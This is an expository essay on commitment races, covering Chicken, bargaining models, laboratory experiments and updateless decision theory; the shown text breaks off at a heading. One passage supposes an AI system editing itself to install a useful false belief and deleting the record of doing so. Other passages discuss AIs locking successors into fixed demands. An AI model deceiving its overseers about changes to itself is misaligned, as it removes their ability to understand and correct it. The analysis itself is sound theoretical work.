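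Neither refusing to look nor holding a false belief works as a commitment if B doesn't know about it, but the false belief then does A much more harm. Suppose again that B dares with probability 0.3 and does not react to A. If A looks, it swerves only when B dares and averages −0.3. If A refuses to look but has accurate beliefs, it always swerves and averages −0.65, which is 0.35 worse than looking. With the false belief, A always dares and averages −3. A could do even worse if B assumes that A knows the odds, since B would then expect A to swerve and have more reason to dare.

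How visible the belief has to be depends on the game. In the manufacturers' market, a firm whose slightly false belief leads it to make 4.1 units instead of 4 earns about 16.2 if the rival notices and adjusts, and 15.99 if not. So this small error is profitable on average even if the rival notices only one time in ten. Heller and Winter show that some error is always small enough to be profitable, provided that the rival has some chance of noticing, though the gain shrinks to zero as that chance does. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, in *What to Maximize if You Must*, similarly conclude that in almost every game, some distortion of a player's goals benefits that player through its effect on opponents.

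A driver in Chicken can only dare or swerve, so A's false belief either changes its choice or makes no difference. If A gets 0 when B notices the belief and −3 on average when B doesn't, B must notice more than 78 per cent of the time for A to do better than the −0.65 it would get by swerving.

### Knowing more without having more power

A reader of Kokotajlo's post on commitment races objected that such races are about knowledge and understanding, not time. The reader argued that an agent that can better predict a commitment's consequences loses less by making it, so more powerful agents will usually beat weaker ones. Kokotajlo agreed that knowledge is part of the race but denied that knowing more means having more power. He imagined knowing nothing and committing to either a plan that benefits him or war. If the other agent knows enough about him to foresee this and is a coward in Kokotajlo's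 sense, it will go along with the plan.

The deluded driver is a version of this example without any act of commitment. A is badly wrong about the odds and gets 0, while B understands the situation perfectly and gets −1. But A's advantage depends on what B knows about A. If B knew as little about A as A knows about B, A's conviction would have no effect on B's choice.

Kokotajlo's example therefore refutes the claim that the better-informed agent always wins, but it doesn't show that ignorance is generally a strength. The deluded agent wins only because its opponent is well informed, has not yet committed and gives way to whatever it foresees. If the opponent is deluded in the same way, both dare. The reader's point about foresight also stands, because an agent that understands its opponents can tell which will yield before deciding whether to dare, while a deluded agent dares against all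 of them.

### Whether an agent can choose to be wrong

An agent that wants a false belief for its effect on others faces a difficulty that doesn't arise when a driver throws out a steering wheel. To see that believing 0.01 would be useful, A has to know that B sees A's beliefs and will respond to them. A also has to regard 0.01 as false, so it currently believes something else. If A then manages to adopt the belief but remembers why, it has good reason to distrust it.

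Tebben argues in *Belief isn't voluntary, but commitment is* that people can choose their commitments even though they can't choose their beliefs. In Tebben's sense, someone committed to the truth of a claim must reason as if it is true and may not reason as if it is false. A could then resolve to reason as if B will swerve while still thinking that B might not. But A would need some way to keep that resolution as B's car approaches, which is the problem that a sincere belief was supposed to solve.

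People can still influence their beliefs indirectly. Heller and Winter's examples include reading only newspapers with a particular slant, consulting biased experts, and passionately following a religion or ideology. They point out that such habits tend to be visible, which gives the other side some evidence that the conviction is real. Beliefs can also shift unintentionally. In an experiment they cite, people assigned to play opposite sides of a lawsuit made different predictions about the real court's decision.

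The difficulty disappears if one party chooses the belief and another holds it. In Kyle and Wang's model, funds know that their managers are overconfident, but the managers don't. In Heller and Winter's more general model, each of two principals chooses the beliefs of an agent that plays on its behalf, and each agent can observe the other's beliefs. Fully rational principals can still prefer agents with false beliefs.

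An AI system that could edit itself might work out which false belief would be most useful, install it, and delete the record of having done so. Or it could leave itself unchanged and send a deluded copy to negotiate. It might also store its old beliefs and restore them afterwards, which would limit the damage to other decisions. But an opponent that knew about the stored beliefs would want to know what could trigger their return. If A could restore its accurate beliefs during the encounter, B would have a reason to keep driving, just as Schelling's seller had a reason to pay the third party to release the buyer from his bet.

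Training could produce the same result without anybody choosing it. In Heller and Winter's evolutionary interpretation, beliefs lead to behaviour, which leads to success or failure, and newcomers tend to copy the beliefs of those who succeed. Nobody needs to know that the beliefs are false. A developer who rewarded an AI system for its results in negotiations could set off a similar process. If its opponents in training could read its confidence and gave way to it, overconfidence would score 0 where accuracy and caution score −0.65, so training would favour overconfidence. If the system later faced opponents that could not read its confidence and dared 30 per cent of the time, it would still dare, and would average −3.

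## What happens when both sides commit without looking

When two drivers refuse to look at each other's cars but know the odds, they allow for the risk that the other won't swerve. Each drives straight only one time in 19, so they crash once in 361 encounters. Drivers who also commit blind, but are each convinced that the other will swerve, don't allow for that risk and crash every time.

The difference also shows when only some drivers are deluded. Suppose these drivers always dare because of a false belief, and the others know how common they are, but nobody can tell which kind of driver is coming. If fewer than one driver in 19 is deluded, the others can compensate by daring less often, and the crash rate stays at 1/361. Above that proportion, the others always swerve, so every crash involves two deluded drivers. The crash rate is then 1 per cent of encounters if a tenth of drivers are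 deluded, and 25 per cent if half are.

Chicken leaves out one source of conflict, because a driver can't choose how much to demand. Bargainers usually can, and they may then clash often even if their beliefs are accurate.

### Demands that one side may be unable to drop

Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) turned Schelling's ideas about competing commitments into a formal model. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, summarises it as a game with two stages. In the first, each side demands a share of a prize. In the second, each side privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to back down. If the demands add up to more than the prize and neither side backs down, there is no deal.

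*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) reproduces Crawford's result with a simpler model. Backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole prize, so each side is either free to back down or stuck with its commitment. If both back down, each takes what the other offered and they split what remains.

Suppose the prize is 100 points, each side has a one-in-four chance of being stuck, and both plan to ask for 50. A could ask for 68 instead. Either side would back down if free, because the other might be stuck. Three times in 16, only A is stuck, and A gets 68. Three times in 16, only B is stuck, and A settles for 50. Nine times in 16, both are free, and A gets 59. In the remaining case, both are stuck and get nothing. A averages about 55 points, more than the 50 it would get by asking for half.

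B has the same incentive, so the equal split isn't stable. Dutta proves that if the probability q of being stuck is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. Above one half, an equal split can still be an equilibrium, because a side that asks for more is too likely to meet an opponent who is also stuck. But for any q there is also an equilibrium in which the sides make incompatible demands and fail to agree with probability q².

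### Why a chance of failure makes both sides try

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result by changing how commitment works. In their model, a bargainer can stay flexible or pay a small cost to attempt a commitment, which binds only with some probability. Their 2007 paper, *Disagreement and Authority*, analysed commitments that never fail, and their 2008 article added attempts that can fail.

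Suppose two sides are again dividing 100 points, and a side loses 1 point for each attempt to commit. If neither side is committed, they split the points equally. If only one is committed, the other accepts whatever that commitment leaves.

Committing to 50 or less is then a waste, because a bargainer who stays flexible gets 50 from a flexible opponent and whatever a committed opponent leaves, without paying for an attempt to commit. This rules out the outcome in which both sides commit to a fair share. Every remaining commitment is to more than 50, so any two of them are incompatible. A side that commits to 60 therefore gains only if the other side turns out not to be committed, and in that case it would have gained more by committing to 100. The only choices left are to stay flexible or to demand all 100.

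The table gives A's average payoff, in points, for three levels of reliability.

| | Attempts never fail | Attempts bind 9 times in 10 | Attempts bind half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay flexible | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A demands everything, B stays flexible | 99 | 94 | 74 |
| A stays flexible, B demands everything | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Both demand everything | −1 | 8.5 | 36.5 |

If attempts to commit never fail, the game is a form of Chicken with three equilibria. In two of them, one side demands everything and the other gives in. In the third, each side demands everything 98 per cent of the time, so they clash 96 per cent of the time and average 1 point each.

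If attempts to commit sometimes fail, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. When each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of binding, A does better by trying to commit to demanding everything, whether B stays flexible (an expected payoff of 94 rather than 50) or also tries to commit (8.5 rather than 5). The same is true of B, so both try, and 81 per cent of negotiations (0.9 × 0.9) end with both sides bound and getting nothing. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of binding, 25 per cent of negotiations end this way.

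Unreliable commitments leave no outcome in which one side gives way, because A still has a reason to try to commit after B has demanded everything. If B's commitment binds, A gets nothing even by yielding. If B's attempt fails, A gets 100 if A's own commitment has held, compared with 50 if A stayed flexible. A therefore risks only the one point it loses by trying. That loss has to be small for the attempt to be worthwhile. A will give up as much as 4.5 points to try if attempts bind nine times in ten, but only about half a point if they bind 99 times in 100.

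In this model, two bargainers who know each other's interests and the size of the prize usually fail to reach a deal without waste when commitments are reliable. They fail because each has to choose before seeing what the other has done, not because either has a false belief. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, contrasts this result with the long-held view among economists that such bargainers should succeed.

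The result depends on how extreme the demands can be. In Chicken, swerving is always better for a driver than crashing, even if the other driver has committed to going straight. Suppose each driver can try to throw out the steering wheel, and each attempt works with probability q. A driver who expects the other to try should try too only if q is below 1/19, and in that case they would crash at most once in 361 encounters. Reliable blind commitments are so much worse in the bargaining game because a demand for everything leaves the other side with no reason to give in.

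### What refusing to look costs here

The outcome changes if one side can see the other's attempt before making its own. Miettinen reports that Li (2011) and Chung and Wood (2019) found that the first side asks for less in this case, leaving the second side just enough that a counter-commitment is not worth the risk.

In the example where commitment attempts bind nine times in ten, A can go first and demand 95 points. B would then average 9.5 points by staying flexible, because A's attempt sometimes fails, and just under 9 by demanding everything. B therefore stays flexible, A averages 89.5, and they never clash.

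If B visibly refuses to look, the two are back in the blind game, where both demand everything and average 8.5 points each. A then averages 81 points less than if B had looked, and B averages 1 point less. If attempts to commit bind only half the time, A would demand about 53 points from a B who looks, and B would average 48.5. Refusing to look would lower B's average by 12 points.

In the Copenhagen experiment, refusing to look helped because both sides then asked for half. If bargainers who don't look demand everything instead, it is better to move second, even from a weak position.

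Looking prevents the clash only if B sees exactly how much A asked for, though B doesn't have to know whether A's attempt succeeded. According to Miettinen, the clash returns if noise could make any demand look to B like any other. Agents who look still have a reason to hurry, and the race to be first becomes more intense as commitments become more reliable. Going first is worth 80 points more than going second when attempts bind nine times in ten, but about 2 points more when they bind half the time.

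### Demands that soften and commitments that expire

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a commitment to demand 100 points is as likely to hold as a commitment to demand 60, and the opponent's commitment is equally likely to hold against either demand. Dutta traces the bleak result to this assumption. If bargainers decide for themselves whether to back down, a larger demand makes the opponent less likely to do so, because the opponent would get less by accepting it.

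To show this, Dutta lets the cost of backing down take any value in a range and lets both sides learn the costs almost exactly, but only after making their demands. Disagreement then disappears if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are common enough. Demanding the entire prize is never an equilibrium. Dutta's example of visible costs is the dispute between the Indian government and the activist Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. Both had taken public positions, but rallies and polls then showed that Hazare had far more support to lose by giving way, and the government backed down.

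Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, extends the idea to bargainers who can make new demands after a failed round. Both sides are impatient, and conceding carries a penalty that grows with the size of the concession. In any equilibrium without random demands, they eventually agree to divide the whole prize, though possibly after a delay. Some equilibria begin with extreme demands that soften over the rounds. If the sides would drop any plan that both could improve on by renegotiating, as bargainers who know each other might, they agree at once.

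How long a commitment lasts matters too. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) studies two sides who take turns making offers. Before each offer, both can commit to a minimum share for that round only. The side making the offer has no reason to commit, since it can see the other's minimum and offer exactly that. The side receiving the offer therefore commits to the largest share the other would rather give than wait for the next round, and they agree immediately. If there are many possible rounds, commitments are almost free, and the prize loses a tenth of its value with each round of waiting, the side that makes the first offer gets about 47 per cent, compared with about 53 per cent without commitments. Miettinen and Perea expect waste to return if commitments also bind in later rounds.

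In 2014, Ellingsen and Miettinen studied bargaining in which both sides commit without looking and commitments wear off at random. The two sides commit to incompatible shares, then wait until one commitment lapses. They lose time but not the whole prize. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the deal is.

With more than two parties, even commitments that last a single round can delay agreement. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) find in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* that if everyone must consent, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the delay grows with the number of parties. If a proposal can pass despite one party's opposition, the wasteful delay disappears, because a party that asks for too much can be left out of the deal. Two bargainers can't leave anyone out, since each needs the other's consent.

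Commitments that hardly ever bind may do little harm. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur considers two sides that usually remain free to compromise, in which case they settle somewhere between their proposals. Both still try to commit, because a tougher opening position moves the compromise in their favour. But their demands are only slightly incompatible, and they almost always reach a deal. Tatur's example is the Greek government's talks with its creditors in 2015. In May, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras ruled out backing down on pensions and labour law, but in July he signed a preliminary agreement that gave way on both in return for €86 billion.

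According to these results, the danger comes only from binding demands that are reliable, last a long time and don't depend on what the other side does. An AI system might be able to make such a commitment, as Kokotajlo fears, but it might equally be able to make one that expires.

### Two-sided commitment in the laboratory

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested two-sided commitment with 288 students in Jena, Germany. Each pair had 12 euros to divide. Player A proposed a division, and player B set the smallest share they would accept. If the pair failed to agree, A got 2 euros and B got nothing. Each participant played 16 rounds in the same role, against a different partner each time.

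A third of the participants played this basic game. In a second version, B could first commit to a minimum share. In the third version, A and B could both commit, at the same time and without seeing each other's choice. Commitments were free and binding, and both players learned of them before A made an offer.

If players care only about money, any two commitments that add up to 12 euros can be an equilibrium, as long as A gets at least 2. But A has little reason to commit, because A can wait to see B's minimum and then match it. B, expecting this, should claim 10 euros.

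The participants, however, both committed when both could, and by the last rounds nearly everyone in either role committed to 5 or 6 euros. Clashes almost vanished, and agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely by the end than in the basic game, where B players went on rejecting low offers. B earned about 2.4 euros more than in the basic game, and A earned about the same.

So people can commit without looking and avoid disaster, and may even waste less than if they could not commit at all. But they needed practice, since agreement in the two-sided version became roughly 2 percentage points more likely with each round, as players learned what others would ask for. Two agents that bind themselves once and for all do not get those rounds. The experiment also left out the chance that a commitment fails, which causes the harm in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, so a player who faced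 a demand for everything could not hope that it would lapse.

Another experiment raises doubts about whether looking helps people as much as theory suggests. Chlaß and Miettinen report that Chen and colleagues (2024) varied whether responders could see the proposer's commitment before making their own. The responders committed in much the same way in both cases.

### Two AIs with different ideas of fairness

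The students in Jena avoided clashes because they converged on the same split. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes two AIs that have no common standard. Each resolves to punish bullying, but one defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so they end up at war.

Both solutions are reasonable definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The two solutions agree when the sides are in symmetrical positions, but can differ when one side has more to gain than the other.

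Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource. The first can use all of them, but the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each gets two thirds of its maximum, so the first gets about 67 units and the second about 33. If the first AI has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, their claims add up to about 117 units, and each regards its own claim as fair and the other's as bullying.

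If each had adopted the other's rule, they would have claimed 50 and 33 units, leaving some over. Their claims clash when each has the rule that favours it. That could happen by chance, but an agent choosing a standard of fairness in its own interest would also tend to choose such a rule.

This can happen even if neither AI has a false belief or wants to exploit anyone. Each only has to fix its standard before learning the other's, and an updateless agent that settles its policy too early could end up in the same position. Kokotajlo does not present such a war as the default outcome, but the example shows that resolving to resist bullies protects agents only if they agree on what counts as bullying.

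### Refusals are compatible, false beliefs are not

Two drivers can both refuse to look without spoiling each other's plans, because each wants to avoid moving second and both succeed. Each has to refuse before the other commits, but gains nothing by refusing first. The danger comes when either driver then commits by throwing out the steering wheel without looking.

False beliefs conflict directly because only one of the two drivers can profit from being convinced that the other will swerve. Each therefore has a reason to acquire the belief first and make it known. A driver who already holds the belief, perhaps because of training, can no longer weigh the risk that the other driver holds it too.

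In the bargaining game with unreliable commitments, a false belief makes less difference to the opening demand. Agents with accurate beliefs already demand everything, so an agent convinced that its opponent will yield can't demand more. The false belief matters when an agent responds to a demand. If A moves first and asks for 95 points, a B with accurate beliefs looks and gives way. If B is certain that A will back down, it still claims everything after seeing the demand, so the two clash 81 per cent of the time.

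Optimism does not always have this effect. Miettinen and Vanberg cite Ali (2006), who found that lasting optimism can delay agreement when several parties must all consent, but not when there are only two. Two optimists can still settle if each takes the other's optimism into account. The deluded drivers, however, crash because each is wrong about what the other will do.

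## The case that updateless agents have no reason to avoid knowledge

An updateless driver holds firm because it follows a plan that looked best in advance, so it doesn't need to be ignorant or deluded. Some decision theorists conclude that information can't hurt such an agent, and that it therefore has no reason to commit before learning what others have done.

### A bet on a coin that has already landed

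The usual introduction to updatelessness is a puzzle from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong. In a common version, an honest stranger who is very good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. On tails, she gives Alice $1,000 only if she predicts that Alice would have paid her $100 on heads. The coin lands heads. The stranger then explains the setup and asks Alice for the $100.

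Paying now gains Alice nothing, since the coin won't be tossed again. But before the toss, the policy of paying was worth half of $1,000 minus half of $100, or $450 on average, while the policy of refusing was worth nothing. (In Nesov's version the prize was $10,000, so paying was worth $4,950.) Alice hears of the game too late to commit herself by contract. With advance notice, she could have agreed to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused to pay, like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer.

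An updateful Alice keeps her $100, so the stranger would have given her nothing on tails. An updateless Alice pays. She knows the coin landed heads and would bet on it, but she doesn't use that fact to choose a new policy, because she judges policies by how they do across both outcomes.

*Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's post to March 2009. That August, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai set out what became updateless decision theory and wrote the puzzle as a short computer program. The agent is a function that takes an observation and returns a decision. On heads, the program runs this function on "heads". On tails, the predictor works out what the function would return for "heads". The same decision affects both halves of the program, so the agent should choose the decision with the best average result across both.

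The best policy depends on the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second stranger, who rewards only people who would have refused to pay the first. If the second stranger also gives $1,000, paying is the better policy only if Alice's prior probability of meeting the second stranger instead of the first is below about 31 per cent.

### How an updateless agent uses what it learns

Another of Wei Dai's examples shows that an updateless agent can learn, despite the name. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Somebody draws them one at a time, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so a perfect score is zero and worse predictions score lower.

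The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same numbers. The updateless agent gives them because the best policy, judged from the start, is one that reacts to the draws. This policy scores −7.98 in total, whatever order the balls come out in. An agent that refused to look at the balls could do no better than to say 1/2 every time, which scores −10 in total.

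*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) makes the general point that an agent that chooses among policies can always choose to act on everything it observes, but an agent that always acts on its latest information can't always imitate one that chooses among policies, as the coin puzzle shows.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a closely related theory and explains how its agents use observations. An ordinary agent discards the possibilities that an observation rules out, then compares its actions. A functional decision theorist keeps its original model of the world and uses the observation to identify which part of its policy it has to fill in. It then considers what would follow if its decision procedure, given this observation, returned one action or another, including the effects wherever somebody else is predicting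 that procedure.

### Chicken against a driver who can predict

In Macé and colleagues' example, a predictor moves first and Alice sees the move before choosing. Her policy must specify a response to each of the two moves she might see, so she has four possible policies. The table shows the outcome of each policy if the predictor foresees it and moves in its own interest.

| Alice's policy | Predictor's move | Alice gets | Predictor gets |
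|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | dares | −1 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of the predictor | dares | −1 | 0 |
| Do the same as the predictor | swerves | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always dare | swerves | 0 | −1 |

An updateful driver who sees the predictor's move does the opposite, because that is the best response to either move. An updateless Alice always dares. When she sees the predictor swerve, she drives on. She would have done the same with her eyes covered, so looking does not make her worse off.

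Copying the predictor's move is also a firm policy, because it makes daring a disaster for the predictor, but it gives both drivers an equal result. An updateless agent that preferred not to exploit others could therefore use it to be firm and fair at once. A blind driver couldn't follow this policy, because it couldn't tell whether the other driver had swerved.

Bertschinger and colleagues observed that a player who moves second cannot credibly ignore what the first player did. An updateless driver can, because her policy is to ignore it and the predictor knows this. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) contains a related proof about a lone agent that judges each policy by its worst average result over a range of probabilities. Free information can't make this agent worse off if it may choose a policy that ignores the information. If every available policy has to react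 to the information, the agent can end up worse off. In one example, the average result it can guarantee falls from 0 to −1/2.

Soares and Fallenstein apply the same reasoning to blackmail. A researcher who has read an AI's source code can release a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. An AI that decides once the virus is out will pay, because $100 million is the smaller loss, so it gets blackmailed. It would avoid the blackmail if its policy were to refuse.

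In a variation of this case, the researcher copies the AI's code before the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. An AI that considers only what its actions cause sees no point in rewriting itself, because this can't alter the copy the researcher is studying. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change. An AI that regards its choice as the output of a procedure that the copy also follows will make the change, and the researcher can foresee this from the old code. Such an agent does not have to hurry to bind itself before others start to study it.

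The second kind of reasoning has no complete formal theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out which facts depend on an agent's decision procedure is perhaps the largest open problem in their approach.

### Why news of a commitment would do no harm

Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who helped to start this line of work, argues that updateless agents neither refuse to learn things nor fear information. In his view, learning means responding to new facts as one's earlier self would have wanted. New facts then can't turn the agent against its own plans, so it has no reason to stay ignorant. He allows one exception, when another agent punishes others just for knowing something and harms itself by doing so. A driver who rammed anyone who glanced at their car would be an example.

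StrivingForLegibility, a LessWrong commenter, argues that updateless agents should not end up in commitment races. Agents race when learning of the others' commitments would harm them, because each wants to commit before learning of a commitment that would deter it. Learning of those commitments doesn't harm an updateless agent. The commenter adds that updateless agents should do at least as well as updateful ones, because they can adopt an updateful policy whenever it looks best. This comparison holds when one judges the policies by the agent's own prior, which may be wrong.

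The claimed advantage of updatelessness over ignorance and false belief appears when driver A might meet either of two kinds of driver. One knows how A makes decisions and responds to it. The other dares 30 per cent of the time, whatever A is like. The table gives A's average payoff against each.

| How A decides | B knows this and responds | B dares 30% of the time regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Looks and gives way | −1 | −0.3 |
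| Visibly refuses to look | −0.53 | −0.65 |
| Falsely believes that B will swerve | 0 | −3 |
| Follows an updateless policy | 0 | −0.3 |

The updateless driver matches the best result in each column because it can use its knowledge of which kind of driver it has met. It also keeps accurate beliefs for other decisions, so it has no reason to undervalue an airbag by a factor of 30, as the deluded driver did.

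If A can't tell the two kinds of driver apart, it has to choose one policy for both. If A's prior puts the share of drivers who respond above about 73 per cent, always daring is better than giving way. Below that, an updateless A would give way to a driver who dares, so updateless agents aren't always stubborn.

StrivingForLegibility also proposes a policy between always daring and always giving way. If A sees that B has thrown out the steering wheel, A should dare just often enough that B would have done better by coordinating with A. B would have got −0.5 if both had swerved. By daring slightly more than one time in 20, A brings B's average payoff just below that, so B gains nothing by committing.

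A does worse with this policy than by always swerving if B has already committed. A then averages about −1.45 instead of −1, and one encounter in 20 ends in a crash. If B foresees the policy and both swerve, A gets −0.5. The policy is therefore better than always swerving if it deters B more than 47 per cent of the time. Always daring is better than always swerving only if B foresees it and swerves more than 90 per cent of the time.

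### Refusing unfair offers part of the time

Yudkowsky suggests a similar rule for dividing money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The post *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes the rule and adapts it to $10. The quotation comes from a novel by Yudkowsky in which older children teach the rule to younger ones.

Suppose the responder considers $5 each fair. If the proposer asks to keep $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer averages slightly less than the $5 an equal split would have earned. If the proposer asks for $7, the responder accepts with a probability a little further below 5/7, so that asking for more always earns the proposer less on average. The table gives the limits these probabilities must stay under.

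| Proposer keeps | Probability of acceptance, just under | Proposer averages, just under | Responder averages, just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 5/7 | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 |

*ultimatum game*, an article credited to Yudkowsky, uses a probability of 83 per cent for the first row, which gives averages of $4.98 for the proposer and $3.32 for the responder. The responder still loses from an unfair offer. The rule only ensures that the proposer does not gain by making one.

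Refusing every offer below $5 would deter a greedy proposer more strongly than Yudkowsky's rule does, but it works badly when the players honestly disagree about what is fair. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* raises the weaker deterrence as an objection to the rule, adding that refusing only some of the time may tempt an optimistic proposer to gamble on a low offer. But as *ultimatum game* points out, if two agents put the fair share at $5 and $4.99, flat refusal would leave them both with nothing, while Yudkowsky's rule would almost always let them reach a deal.

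The rule would also usually prevent war between Kokotajlo's two AIs, in which the first claims about 67 of the 100 units and the second claims 50. If the first proposes its own split, the second accepts with a probability of just under three in four. If the second proposes an equal split, the first accepts with a probability of just under two in three. Neither profits from having an idea of fairness that favours itself. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the approach to games in which each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

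People in the Copenhagen experiment sometimes behaved as though they followed such a rule. Yudkowsky's rule requires rejecting demands for 65 of the 100 points slightly more than 23 per cent of the time, and B players rejected them about that often. They rejected demands for 80 almost twice as often as the rule requires. This doesn't show that anyone was randomising, since some people may always accept such demands and others always refuse. But a proposer who doesn't know which kind of person they will meet faces the same incentive either way.

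Yudkowsky argues that the rule also removes the benefit of committing first. If somebody announces that they will take $6 or leave both sides with nothing, he would hand over the $6 with a probability just under 5/6, no matter how early they committed. In his view, commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He has since agreed that there is a basic problem he doesn't know how to solve, and said he was describing properties a solution should have. His article likewise presents the rule as an informal suggestion that nobody has derived from a formal theory.

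The rule also needs a separate standard of fairness, because the formula doesn't determine which side is right about what is fair. An agent that called $8 its fair share could use the same formula to accept an equal split less than 40 per cent of the time, which would make $8 the proposer's best offer. A proposer who thinks $5 is fair could reply by agreeing to the demand for $8 with a probability just under 5/8, so that the demand earns less than $5 on average. Each side can thus stop the other from profiting.

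### What the other side has to foresee

An updateless policy changes what others do only if they can predict it and adjust to it. The prediction need not be perfect. In the coin puzzle with a $1,000 prize, paying is the better policy if the stranger predicts people correctly more than 55 per cent of the time. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 90 per cent of the time. With their payoffs, cooperating earns 1.8 on average and defecting earns 1.2. Chicken requires more accurate prediction because a crash is so bad.

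An opponent with limited computing power may also be unable to simulate a complicated agent, and no opponent can foresee a decision that depends on a truly random number. An agent that wants its firmness to deter others therefore has a reason to make its policy simple and easy to check.

With partial refusals, the other side needs to know the odds and trust that the agent will keep to them. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how an employee who ran a risk analytics team tried this with their boss. The employee promised to stay if given the top performance rating, but said there was only a 90 per cent chance of staying after an average rating and a 50 per cent chance after the worst. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a ten-sided die, got a six and stayed. The boss did not see the roll. The employee had offered to use a random number generator with a seed fixed in advance,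 which would have made cheating detectable, but the company didn't think it necessary. One commenter warned that the same approach would destroy trust in most workplaces.

When a prediction fails, the agent has to carry out a policy that no longer does it any good. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case in 1984. One of two people on an island enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The victim becomes someone who ignores all threats and makes this plain, which ends the slavery because further threats would be pointless. Later the enslaver forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb over a coconut. The victim refuses, and the enslaver kills them both. Parfit thought it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore this last threat. Defenders of updatelessness reject this distinction and hold that if the policy was the right one to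 adopt, it is right to follow it even when it turns out badly.

An opponent may also foresee the policy and not adjust to it, perhaps because the opponent is updateless too. Another commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagines a proposer who fixed an offer of $2 before hearing who the responder would be. A responder who follows Yudkowsky's rule accepts just under 5/8 of the time and averages about $1.25, instead of the $2 it would get by always accepting. Its refusals have no effect on the offer.

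## The case that updateless agents still race

An updateless driver who always dares does well against a driver who foresees this and swerves. But if the other driver has adopted the same policy for the same reason, neither will swerve. Critics use cases like this to argue that updateless agents can end up in commitment races too.

### When neither driver responds to the other

Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, grants defenders of updatelessness two claims he considers doubtful. The first is that an agent can follow an updateless policy when the time comes, even though choosing updatefully works well almost everywhere else. The second is that opponents will believe the agent will follow that policy.

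If both hold, DiGiovanni accepts that an updateless agent may avoid foolish commitments, such as those that overlook a fact it could have used without weakening its position. But the agent still has a reason not to let its demand depend on the other side's demand, because an opponent can exploit a demand that adjusts. When two agents reason like this, they are again playing the ordinary game of Chicken, where neither driver can react to the other's move.

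With the running example's payoffs, each driver then dares if its prior probability that the other will dare is below 1/19, or about 5.3 per cent. Suppose A's prior is 2 per cent. A expects to lose 0.2 points by daring and 0.51 by swerving, so its policy is to dare. If B's prior is 10 per cent, B expects to lose 1 point by daring and 0.55 by swerving, so B swerves and A wins. If B's prior is 4 per cent, B expects to lose 0.4 by daring and 0.52 by swerving, so B dares too.

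| A's prior that B will dare | B's prior that A will dare | What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | both dare | −10 | −10 |
| 2% | 10% | A dares, B swerves | 0 | −1 |
| 10% | 20% | both swerve | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The two drivers who crash each followed the policy that looked best from their prior, and both priors were much too optimistic. Neither driver ignored evidence or miscalculated. The deluded driver in the earlier examples crashes in the same way, except that an updateless driver can see the crash coming.

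Each driver could try to avoid this by making an exception for opponents who can no longer turn. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk considers a similar idea. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and neither can check what the other has done until later. Each could promise to drop its demand if the other turns out to have made an incompatible one. But an AI known to back down in this case gives the other a reason to demand a lot, so each may prefer to make no exceptions.

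In Chicken, this is the earlier choice between always daring and always giving way, so A's prior favours the exception only if it puts the share of drivers who are already bound above one in ten. If two drivers both think the share is lower than that, both will leave the exception out, and each will then face an opponent who is already bound.

DiGiovanni also warns against inferring that intelligent agents will avoid fighting because it is wasteful. The risk of a crash may be worth taking ex ante, especially for an agent that minds conflict less than others do, even though a crash always looks like a mistake ex post. A driver that loses only 2 points in a crash, instead of 10, would dare whenever it thought the other driver's chance of daring was below one in three.

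He does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he objects to the claim that updatelessness guarantees this.

### An objection from 1992
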